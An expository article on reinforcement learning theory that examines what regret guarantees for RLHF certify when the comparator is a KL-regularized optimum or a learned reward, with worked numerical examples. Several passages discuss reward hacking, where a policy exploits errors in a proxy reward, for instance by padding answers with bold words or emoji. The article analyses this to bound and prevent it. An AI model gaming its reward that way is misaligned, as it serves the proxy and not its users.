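# What a performance guarantee certifies when its benchmark is a surrogate objective

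## Guarantees, comparators and objectives

In machine learning theory, a performance guarantee is a theorem that bounds how far a learned decision rule can fall short of another rule, called the comparator or benchmark, on a numerical scale called the objective. Whoever proves the theorem chooses both the comparator and the objective. In work on language models that learn from human judgements, and on agents that learn under safety limits, the comparator is rarely the best possible rule and the objective is rarely what people ultimately care about. Such a guarantee can be correct and tight even when the system serves its users poorly, and how poorly depends on the comparator and the objective.

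### Policies, rewards and comparisons

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. A reward is a number assigned to a response to a given prompt, and the value of a policy is its average reward over the prompts that arrive and its own random choices. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats the general case, in which each action also affects the next situation and value adds up the rewards along the way. Analyses of language models often assume instead that a response does not affect the next prompt.

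The true reward is the score that would measure what people actually want. Most theorems assume that it exists, but nobody observes it. Developers have comparisons instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the answers of several language models. Asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second, longer answer. The record includes that preference but no reason for it, so the annotator may have chosen the answer for its accuracy, caution or length.

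To get from comparisons to scores, theorists usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Chen and colleagues note that because only differences enter, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. The added amount cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's, but it matters when judging how good a policy is in absolute terms. A prompt with only acceptable responses and a prompt with only harmful ones can produce identical comparison data, so comparisons alone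 cannot establish that the comparator is any good.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such data in two stages. Beforehand, developers usually train the model to imitate responses that people have written, and the result serves as the reference policy, π_ref. In the first stage they fit a learned reward: they search for the scoring function that makes the recorded preferences most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. In practice this is often a second language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. In the second stage they train the policy to maximise

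(average learned reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the policy gives a response divided by the probability the reference policy gives it. If the policy always gives one particular response, and the reference policy gives that response one time in a hundred, the divergence is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. With a KL weight β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 units of reward. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses of the learned reward. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), merges the two stages and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using a formula that links each reward function to the policy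 that maximises the penalised objective.

Liu and colleagues call the learned reward a "surrogate objective" for training the policy. The term is also useful for any other quantity, such as a penalised reward, that a theorem bounds in place of the true reward.

### Regret, and what the probability covers

Regret is the amount by which a learner's value falls below the comparator's. For a single trained policy, it is one difference in value. For a learner that updates its policy over many rounds, it is the sum of the shortfalls in each round. Theorists look for learners whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

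A learner with low average regret can still do badly in some rounds. Suppose its total regret is 200 over 10,000 rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. The average is 0.02 per round, but the learner may have failed completely in 200 rounds and done perfectly in the rest. Chen and colleagues show how to turn a bound on total regret into a bound for a single policy by picking one of the policies used along the way at random. If the expected average regret is 0.02, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds ten times its average at most a tenth of the time) implies that the chosen policy's regret is at most 0.2 with probability at least 90%. This argument gives no such guarantee for the last policy the learner used.

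A typical theorem of this kind concerns UCB-VI, an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. In an environment with S situations and A actions, over K episodes of H steps each, its regret is at most of order √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ with probability at least 1−δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound takes its best form, in which the first term dominates, only once K exceeds roughly S³AH³, or about five million episodes for ten situations, five actions and ten steps.

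The phrase "with probability at least 1−δ" refers to chance events inside the theorem's model: which situations come up, how the environment responds, the algorithm's own randomness and, in RLHF, which responses annotators happen to prefer. With δ = 0.05, if someone repeated the entire training run many times in a world that satisfied the assumptions, the bound would fail in at most about one run in twenty. The 5% does not cover the chance that the assumptions are false. For most of their monograph, Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function in advance, so their δ does not cover errors in the reward. The phrase also does not apply to single responses, because value is an average. A model that gives a response worth 0 instead of 1 once in ten thousand prompts loses 0.0001 of value, which is well within a regret of 0.02.

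### The three-term identity

Write V for value under the true reward and S for the objective in the theorem. Let π† be the policy with the highest true value, π_c the comparator and π̂ the learned policy. What people lose by using the learned policy instead of the best one is then

V(π†) − V(π̂) = [V(π†) − V(π_c)] + [S(π_c) − S(π̂)] + [(V−S)(π_c) − (V−S)(π̂)].

This is pure bookkeeping and needs no assumptions: V(π_c), S(π_c) and S(π̂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancel. The brackets are, in order:

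- the comparator gap, which is the true value given up by aiming at π_c and not at the best policy;
- the certified regret, which is the learner's shortfall on the theorem's own scale;
- the mismatch of objectives, which is the difference between the error S makes about the comparator and the error it makes about the learner.

A regret theorem bounds the certified regret and nothing else. Some invented numbers show how much that can leave out.

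| Policy | True value V | Objective S | V − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy π† | 1.00 | not needed | not needed |
| Comparator π_c | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Learned policy π̂ | 0.53 | 0.78 | −0.25 |

The certified regret is only 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02. The comparator gap is 0.30 and the mismatch is 0.15, so the true shortfall is 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.47. If more data reduced the certified regret to zero without changing the other two terms, the shortfall would still be 0.45.

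An objective S that overrates every policy by the same amount creates no mismatch, because the mismatch is the difference between S's errors on the two policies, and the common error cancels. If S is off by at most ε for each policy, the mismatch is at most 2ε. The error is the reward model's error when S is a learned reward, and the KL penalty when S is the true reward minus that penalty.

The mismatch can also be negative. If it is −0.10 instead of 0.15 in the example, the learned policy has a true value of 0.78, which beats the comparator by 0.08. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It proves that errors in a proxy reward can be harmful, harmless or helpful in training by policy gradient, which adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher reward. Even an error that changes the ranking of policies can help, while one that preserves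 the ranking can slow training. These results concern the path training takes, and therefore which π̂ it produces.

Still, the mismatch systematically tends to be positive, because training selects the learned policy for its high S, and S can be high because it is wrong. An action tried only a few times can have the highest recorded average by luck, and a learner that picks the highest average will pick it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) calls this effect spurious correlation and gives it a separate term in a decomposition much like the one above. There the comparator is the true optimum, so the comparator gap is zero. The mismatch splits into the estimation error along the learner's own behaviour and the estimation error along the optimal policy's behaviour. The second error cannot be eliminated, because it comes from the limited information in the data.

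The same tendency causes reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses reward hacking as the distance between a policy's true value and its proxy value, and proposes choosing the reward model that minimizes the largest such distance over policies. This would also limit the mismatch, because the largest distance bounds the error for every policy, including the comparator and the learner. However, the paper acknowledges that in RLHF the size of the error is unknown and only further human feedback can sample it.

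### Why theorists change the comparator

If the comparator were always the best possible policy, there would be no comparator gap. Theorists use weaker comparators because many problems have no solution when the comparator is the true optimum.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. If the rewards are 1 and 0, then whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the actions, its expected loss is at least half the available reward in one of the two possible arrangements. No algorithm can avoid this result without an added assumption or a different comparator. Some work changes the comparator so that it starts from the agent's current state. An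 agent stuck in Hell then counts as successful, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues object to this and instead compare the agent with a mentor whom it can ask for help, and who may be less than optimal.

The obstacle can also be that a good action is too rare to find. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner choose any number between 0 and 1 to minimize loss. The expected loss is 0.25 at the midpoint and rises with distance from it, except at a single unknown number where it drops to 0.10. No algorithm can find that number in finitely many rounds, so every algorithm loses at least 0.15 per round against the true optimum, or 1,500 over 10,000 rounds. The paper instead measures regret against a "smoothed" comparator, which must spread its choice evenly over a band of width 2h around some number. The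 single good number then doesn't affect the comparator's expected loss, and the best band is centered on the midpoint. Regret against that band grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, with no assumption about the shape of the loss.

With h = 0.1, the best smoothed policy has an expected loss of 0.325, which is 0.225 per round worse than the true optimum. This difference is the comparator gap, which the theorem does not cover. *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022) defends the choice of comparator as a "no needle in the haystack" principle: a benchmark should not depend on rare actions that nobody could find with reasonable effort. That is sensible for a search problem, but less so if the rare response is the one people need.

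A comparator may also be attainable in principle but take many rounds to match. Chen and colleagues present a bound for an online form of RLHF, using as comparator the best policy under the true reward with the KL penalty included. The bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but it includes a factor of exp(2r + r/β), where r limits the size of the rewards and β sets the strength of the penalty. At r = 1, this factor is about 20 when β = 1 and about 163,000 when β = 0.1. In simulations, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) finds that regret over T rounds grows like log T when the penalty is strong and like √T when it is weak. For 10,000 rounds, these are about 9 and 100, before constants.

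So a fast rate depends partly on the comparator. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows this by evaluating the same fitted reward in two ways. KL-regularized regret compares the whole randomized policy with the best penalised one. Temperature-zero regret measures only the true reward lost by always giving the response that the learned reward ranks highest. For example, if two responses have true rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1, then the best penalised policy gives the better response 73% of the time. A learner that underestimates the difference in reward as 0.5 gives it 62% of the time, so its KL-regularized regret is about 0.03. Its temperature-zero regret is zero because it ranks the two responses correctly.

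With n comparisons from the reference policy, the known bound on KL-regularized regret shrinks like 1/n, while Kang's bound on temperature-zero regret shrinks exponentially in n. Kang's result requires that the true reward lie in the class the learner searches, and that the best response beat every other response by a fixed margin under every reward in that class. In the online version, the model keeps sampling randomized responses to collect feedback, and the bound excludes the reward lost on them.

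Each of the common comparators addresses one of these difficulties. The regularized optimum is the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that people often compete with it even though they care only about the unpenalised cost. When the learned reward replaces the true one, the comparator is the best policy under the reward model. The best covered policy is the best among those whose behaviour the data represent well, and *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) states its bound for any comparator that meets a coverage condition of this kind. The best policy in the class is the best one the algorithm can output. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be worse than the unrestricted optimum when the network cannot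 represent that optimum.

When many people disagree, the comparator is often the policy with the best average outcome across them. In constrained problems, it is the policy that earns the most reward while keeping expected costs under set limits, and those costs may be learned. In safe exploration, it is either a mentor's policy or the best option the learner can reach without trying any option it has not certified as safe.

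## The regularized optimum

The usual comparator in the theory of RLHF is the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. In most theorems about it, the objective uses the true reward, which the learner estimates from data, so any shortfall in the comparator's true reward is due to the penalty and not to a faulty reward. An explicit formula for the comparator shows how large that shortfall can be.

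### The formula and the regret identity

Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the true reward of response y. The penalised objective of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Now consider the policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the objective, and the reference policy cancels out:

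J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π_β is the unique maximiser, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly

J(π_β) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π_β).

With many prompts, both sides become averages over prompts. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* uses Lagrange multipliers to derive the same formula for the maximiser. The identity also extends to problems with several steps, where *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) writes the regret as a sum of such divergences, one per step.

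Regularized regret is therefore β times a distance between two randomized policies. It is zero only if the learner matches the comparator's whole distribution, including the probability the comparator puts on worse responses. A learner that gives the best response more often than the comparator does also has positive regret.

To convert this regret into true reward, let π† be the policy with the highest true value and suppose the learned policy π̂ has regularized regret ε. Since π_β maximises J, J(π†) is at most J(π_β), which equals J(π̂) + ε. Writing each J as true value minus penalty gives

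V(π†) − V(π̂) ≤ β KL(π† ‖ π_ref) − β KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) + ε.

If the best policy always gives one response, and the reference policy gives that response with probability p, the first term on the right is β ln(1/p). More data can reduce ε, but the rest of the bound depends on β and on how far the best policy is from the reference.

### A rare good response and a rare harmful one

Suppose a good response has reward 1 and probability 1% under the reference policy, and the only alternative has reward 0. The formula multiplies the odds of the good response, which start at 1 to 99, by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5, the factor is about 7, and the good response has a probability of about 7% at the optimum. At β = 0.25, the factor is 55 and the probability is 36%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is 99.6%.

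So at β = 0.25, a learner with zero regularized regret still loses 0.64 of the 1 unit of reward available. This loss is consistent with the conversion inequality, whose right-hand side is 0.90 when ε = 0.

A policy that always gave the good response would incur a penalty of 0.25 × ln 100 = 1.15, so its penalised objective would be −0.15. The optimum scores 0.11 and the untrained reference policy scores 0.01, so the policy people would like best scores below the model they started with.

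If the rewards are reversed, so that the rare response is harmful and has reward 0 while the common alternative has reward 1, the optimum at β = 0.25 gives the harmful response about 185 times in a million. The true gap is only 0.000185, but a service that answered ten million such prompts would give about 1,850 harmful responses and still have zero regret. The probability of the harmful response is above zero for every positive β, because the formula only reweights responses. Kang notes that the optimum and the reference policy rule out exactly the same responses.

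| KL weight β | Chance of the rare good response | True gap at zero regret | Regret of the untrained reference | Rare harmful responses per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.97 | 0.007 | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 1,370 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 185 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

*The regret column refers to the example with the rare good response.*

The two cases differ because the KL divergence from the reference policy is much larger in the first. Always giving the rare good response produces a divergence of 4.6 nats. Never giving the rare harmful one produces a divergence of 0.01 nats, since the other response already has 99% of the probability. The regularized optimum is therefore good at removing occasional faults from a mostly sound reference policy, but poor at promoting good behaviour that the reference policy seldom shows. If the harmful response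 were the common one, the first case would apply.

The size of the reward gap also affects how strongly the comparator suppresses a response. At β = 0.25, a harmful response with a reward 5 units below the alternative would have its odds cut by a factor of exp(20), or nearly half a billion. The comparator therefore strongly suppresses severe harm, as long as the reward reflects how severe it is.

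The table's regret column shows another weakness. At β = 1, the reference policy has a regularized regret of 0.007 without any training, although it gives the good response only 1% of the time. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves more generally that the reference policy's regularized regret is at most H³/(8β), where H is roughly the number of steps that matter. For a single response with reward between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/(8β). With a large enough β, the reference policy therefore meets any target for regularized regret before a learner sees any data.

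### Fast rates and what they assume

Much of the recent interest in this comparator comes from how quickly a learner can match it. In ordinary reward maximisation, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of 1/ε² samples in the worst case. Early analyses of the penalised problem gave the same rate because they dropped the penalty partway through the proof.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, kept the penalty in the proof and obtained a faster rate. The penalised objective is smooth and has its maximum at π_β, so small deviations from π_β barely lower it. An error of size δ in the estimated reward therefore causes regret of order δ²/β, not δ. With n samples the error is typically of order 1/√n, so the regret is of order 1/(βn), and reaching regret ε takes on the order of 1/(βε) samples. For β = 0.25 and ε = 0.001,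 that is 4,000 samples, compared with a million at the 1/ε² rate, ignoring constants.

The algorithm behind this result has two stages. It first collects responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes the corresponding optimum. It then collects more responses from that intermediate policy and refits on all the data. The proof assumes that the true reward lies in the class the learner searches, that rewards have a known limit B, and that the learner can compute the optimum exactly for any reward. It also assumes that data from the reference policy are enough to determine the reward of every possible response, up to a factor D². The first stage takes on the order of D²/β² samples, or 10,000 when D² = 100 and β = 0.1. The number of samples in both stages also grows with B, like B² when people give numerical ratings and like exp(B) when they give comparisons. For B = 5 these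 factors are 25 and about 150.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For small ε and β below 1/4, every algorithm needs at least on the order of min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} samples on some problems, times a factor for the size of the reward class. The first term is smaller only when β > ε, so the fast rate is possible only when the penalty weight is larger than the accuracy sought.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the coverage assumption for a learner that gathers its own data. Its algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses with little data, then plays the regularized optimum for the increased reward. A standard analysis bounds regret using the sum of the bonuses, which shrink roughly like 1/√t by round t and so total about 200 over 10,000 rounds. Because the regularized objective is smooth around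 its maximum, the new analysis can use the sum of their squares instead, which shrink like 1/t and total about 10. Regret therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

This proof still assumes that the true reward lies in the class and that the class has a finite eluder dimension, which roughly counts how often new data can differ from what earlier data predicted. The feedback consists of numerical rewards, although the authors expect the result to carry over to comparisons.

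*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) obtains the 1/ε rate for a fixed dataset under a weaker coverage condition. Its learner is pessimistic, meaning that it subtracts an uncertainty allowance from each estimated reward. As a result, the data need to cover only the responses that the regularized optimum gives, rather than every response. Under a KL penalty, the required sample size still grows in proportion to a coverage measure, and a lower bound shows that some such factor is unavoidable. Stronger penalties, such as the chi-squared divergence, remove this factor.

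That coverage condition refers to π_β, which is easier to cover than the best policy π†. In the rare-good-response example at β = 0.25, π_β gives the good response 36 times as often as the reference policy, while π† gives it 100 times as often. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio of π_β to the reference policy can never exceed exp(1/β). The data can cover π_β partly because it puts less probability than π† on good responses that the data rarely contain.

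Liu determines the rate, up to logarithmic factors, for multi-step problems in which the learner knows the rewards and can query a simulator. With K situation–action pairs, the number of samples needed is of order KH³/(ε·max{ε, β}) for small enough ε, and no algorithm can use fewer, even if it chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The fast regime again ends at β = ε. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* proves fast rates for every strongly convex penalty, not only KL. A strongly convex penalty is one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

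### The same results in true reward

A learner can have logarithmic regularized regret and still lose a very large amount of true reward. In the rare-good-response example at β = 0.25, a learner that played the regularized optimum from the first round would have zero regularized regret over 10,000 rounds but would lose about 6,400 units of true reward. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret might not have optimal ordinary regret. In their setting, where a learner chooses among K actions over T rounds, regularized regret is close to K(log T)²/β when the penalty is strong. Once β falls below about √(K/T), it is close to √(KT), as in the problem with no penalty. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the switch happens at β ≈ 0.03.

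One alternative is to keep the comparator but measure the shortfall in true reward. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* does this with unregularized suboptimality, which it defines as the learned policy's expected cost minus that of the regularized optimum. The cost is the paper's true objective and measures how much editing a user has to do. In terms of reward, unregularized suboptimality is V(π_β) − V(π̂).

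In the three-term identity, this quantity is the sum of the certified regret and the mismatch of objectives. It excludes the comparator gap, V(π†) − V(π_β), and can be negative because a learner can beat the comparator.

The paper bounds unregularized suboptimality by the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses. If the average distance is at most d and costs lie between 0 and c, the suboptimality is at most 2dc. This bound can be joined to the regret identity through Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1, a regularized regret of ε then gives

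V(π_β) − V(π̂) ≤ √(ε / (2β)).

With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.25, the limit is 0.045, or 45 times the regret. The fast rate can therefore disappear even before the comparator gap enters, because regret that shrinks like 1/n guarantees only that the true shortfall against the same comparator shrinks like 1/√n. The inequality can be nearly tight. At β = 1, the earlier learner that estimated a reward difference of 1 as 0.5 has a regularized regret of 0.028 but loses 0.109 of true value against the comparator, where the inequality allows 0.118.

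The comparator gap adds to this. Suppose two responses have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by D. The optimum gives the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(D/β)), so it loses an average of D/(1 + exp(D/β)) in true reward. The loss is small when D is tiny, because the responses are almost equally good, and when D is large, because the optimum almost never gives the worse one. It peaks at about 0.28β, when D ≈ 1.28β. If the better response has reference probability 0.01, the peak loss is about 2.6β.

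A guarantee that keeps the comparator gap below ε for every possible reward therefore needs β of order ε. With reference probability 0.01 and ε = 0.01, β can be at most about 0.004. With β of order ε, the rate 1/(βε) becomes 1/ε² again. Liu makes the same calculation for multi-step problems with a uniform reference policy: to approximate the unregularized optimum to accuracy ε, β must be about ε divided by H times the logarithm of the number of actions, which brings the rate back to KH³/ε². The fast rate measures progress towards a comparator that is a fixed distance from the best policy, and reducing that distance removes the rate's advantage.

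### What a margin changes

The worst case depends on reward differences about as small as β. Suppose instead that the best response to each prompt beats every other response by at least a margin Δ. If the reference policy gives the best response with probability p, the formula puts at most

[(1 − p)/p] · exp(−Δ/β)

on all the other responses together. With rewards between 0 and 1, the comparator gap is no larger than this. The bias now falls exponentially as β shrinks, where before it fell only in proportion to β.

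With p = 0.01 and Δ = 1, bringing the bound to 0.01 requires β ≈ 0.11, and bringing it to 0.0001 requires β ≈ 0.07. Making the bound a hundred times smaller therefore requires reducing β by about a third. At such a β, reaching regularized regret ε takes on the order of ln(1/ε)/(Δε) samples, which is far fewer than 1/ε² when ε is much smaller than Δ.

A margin also makes regularized regret a better indicator of true loss. For example, if two responses have equal reference probabilities and rewards one unit apart, and β = 0.1, a learner that gives the worse response 1% of the time loses 0.01 of true reward and has a regularized regret of about 0.004. The comparator almost never gives that response, so the KL divergence weights it heavily.

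The benefit depends on the size of Δ. If Δ is 0.1 instead of 1, β has to be ten times smaller for the same bound. A strict margin is also implausible for open-ended text, because a good answer usually has near-copies that differ by a word or a comma and are almost as good. These near-copies are harmless for the comparator gap, since putting probability on an equally good paraphrase doesn't increase it. The relevant margin there is between the group of good answers and the rest. Near-copies matter more for results that require a single best response.

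### Temperature-zero regret

Kang uses such a margin to separate learning the reward from recovering the randomized policy. Temperature-zero regret counts only the reward lost by always giving the response that the learned reward ranks highest. It becomes zero as soon as that response is the right one for essentially every prompt. Regularized regret can stay positive long after that, while the learner is still adjusting its response probabilities.

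The proof requires that the reward class contain the true reward, that a fixed margin hold under every reward in the class, and that the class be compact. Compactness means roughly that, for any desired accuracy, some finite list of rewards approximates every member of the class that closely.

Together these assumptions imply that a candidate reward either picks the right response for essentially every prompt or has a temperature-zero regret above some fixed positive amount. Any candidate of the second kind also predicts people's comparisons worse than the true reward does, by at least some gap γ in average log loss. The chance that such a candidate fits n random comparisons at least as well as the true reward falls exponentially in n, and so does the expected regret. If the learner collects data online, the expected regret per round shrinks fast enough that the total stays below a fixed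 limit, however many rounds there are.

The constants can be enormous. For pairwise comparisons and rewards no larger than 1 in size, the offline bound at a gap of γ = 0.1 falls by a factor of e for about every 93,000 comparisons. Online, the learner's own policy may seldom show annotators the responses that would expose an error, so the proof divides γ by exp(4/β). The limit on total regret depends on 1/γ², so it grows by a factor of exp(8/β), which is about 8 × 10¹³ at β = 0.25. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it may be too large to be informative for any practical number of them.

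Kang's simulations are much more favourable than the constants. They use six possible responses, a linear reward model and a uniform reference policy. Averaged over 50 online runs, temperature-zero regret per round fell to nearly zero well before the hundredth round. In 200 offline runs with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the average regret better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a logarithmic scale).

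The test problem was favourable by design. The program tried candidate problems until it found one, the 47th, with a margin of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The margin holds for that problem's true reward but not for every reward in the class, because one of them scores all six responses equally. Kang states this and presents the simulations as an illustration, not a check of the theorem's conditions. The simulations still suggest that fast learning of the best response may not need the margin to hold for every reward in the class.

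Temperature-zero regret evaluates the top-ranked response, but RLHF usually deploys the stochastic policy. In the rare-good-response example at β = 0.25, a learner with a perfect reward has zero temperature-zero regret, yet the policy it trains gives the good response only 36% of the time. Kang's measure fits applications where a reward model picks the final answer from a set of candidates.

The theorem ranks every response the reference policy could give, so a developer still has to find the top-ranked one. If the good response has probability 0.01, a developer who draws 100 candidates from the reference policy has a 63% chance of seeing it, and needs 459 draws for a 99% chance. Selecting the top-ranked response also removes the penalty from the final choice, which makes the assumption that the reward class is correct more important.

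### The case for staying near the reference

The losses above count as losses only if reward is all that matters. There are also reasons to want a policy that stays close to the reference, and some support this comparator more strongly than others.

One reason to regularize is that the reward is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that human feedback covers a tiny fraction of possible interactions, so a model trained purely for reward may fail badly on slightly different inputs. They mention policies that raise their learned reward by filling answers with bold words or emoji. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the aim as moving the policy enough to improve its behaviour without optimising the reward proxy where it is unreliable.

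The formula for π_β fits this idea because it has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Liu builds on this reading, in which learning a near-optimal policy is the same as approximating the posterior. In the rare-good-response example, good responses have a prior probability of 1%, and evidence favoring them by a factor of 55 raises it to 36%. If the reward is only weak evidence that a response is good, stopping at 36% may be sensible.

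This argument supports the penalty better than it supports the theorem's benchmark. In the theorems, r is the true reward and β is fixed. As data accumulate, the learner's uncertainty about r shrinks to zero, but the comparator's penalty stays the same. If uncertainty were the reason for the penalty, β should fall as the evidence grows, moving the comparator towards π†. A fixed β makes sense for uncertainty that more comparisons cannot resolve, such as doubt about whether annotators' choices reflect what people want. But then r is no longer the true reward, and whether a KL penalty protects against such errors is a separate question, and the answer is less reassuring.

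Another reason to regularize is that the reference policy may have qualities that the reward leaves out. Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite the "alignment tax", a loss of earlier abilities during RLHF, and note that preference training without regularization can lower scores on mathematics benchmarks. They add that plain reward maximization often assumes a deterministic best policy, which suits generative models poorly because users may want varied responses. On this view, staying close to the reference is part of the goal, so V understates the value of the regularized optimum.

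That defence holds only if β gives the right weight to divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.25, it implies that the benefit of always giving the good response in the example does not justify a divergence of 4.6 nats. This might be reasonable if the divergence comes from losing fluency or variety, but unreasonable if it comes from losing a habit of giving bad answers. The KL penalty is the same in either case. Developers generally choose a β that works well in training, and the proofs don't tie it to how much people value what the reference policy does.

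Some developers replace the reference with the newly trained policy and start again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that k rounds of this, each solved exactly, lead to the same optimum as one round with β/k. In the rare-good-response example with β = 1, one round raises the probability of the good response from 1% to 2.7%, four rounds raise it to 36%, and ten raise it to 99.6%. The policy can therefore move far from the original model even when every round has zero regret against its own comparator. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the learned reward, but resetting the reference gave a significantly higher true reward than lowering β did. The paper attributes this difference to the path that training takes, which the formula for the optimum does not include.

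## The learned reward in place of the true one

A regret guarantee for a policy trained on a fixed learned reward compares that policy with the best policy under the learned reward. Its implications for the true reward depend on where the learned reward is wrong, and outcomes can be very bad even when the average error is small.

### When the error is small everywhere

Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one, and V and V̂ for the corresponding values. Suppose r̂ is within δ of r for every response to every prompt. Since a value is an average of rewards, V̂(π) is then within δ of V(π) for every policy π. If the trained policy π̂ has a learned value within ε of the highest possible, then its shortfall against the truly best policy π† is limited:

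V(π†) ≤ V̂(π†) + δ ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε + δ ≤ V(π̂) + ε + 2δ.

The true regret is therefore at most the learned-reward regret plus 2δ, where 2δ bounds the effect of the mismatch between the two objectives. The factor of 2 is necessary. If two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0.8 and the learned reward gives both 0.9, then δ is 0.1. A policy that always gives the worse response has no regret under the learned reward but a true regret of 0.2, which equals 2δ.

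The inequality also holds when both objectives include the same KL penalty, and an error shared by all responses to a prompt still cancels. The condition is demanding because it must hold "for every response". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a developer can check the learned reward on only a tiny fraction of them.

### When the error is small only on average

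Developers can estimate a learned reward's average error on responses like those in its training data. Suppose one bad response has a true reward of 0, every other response has a true reward of 1, and the reference policy gives the bad response once in 10,000 times. The learned reward gives the bad response a 10 and is right about all the others, so its average error is 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001. A set of 1,000 comparisons, or 2,000 responses, has an 82% chance of not containing the bad response.

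A policy that maximizes the learned reward gives the bad response every time. It has zero learned-reward regret and a true regret of 1, the largest possible. The transfer inequality still holds, but with δ = 10 it only guarantees a true regret of at most 20. A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. The regularized optimum under this learned reward gives the bad response 0.9% of the time at β = 2, 45% at β = 1 and 99.98% at β = 0.5.

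The damage comes from the shift between the responses in the training distribution and those the policy gives. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the resulting difference between the policy's learned and true values by the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on its training distribution, multiplied by √(1 + χ²). Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the training distribution, and 1 + χ² is the average, over the policy's responses, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the training distribution. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the multiplier is 100 for a policy that always gives the bad response. Their product is 10, exactly the difference between that policy's learned and true values.

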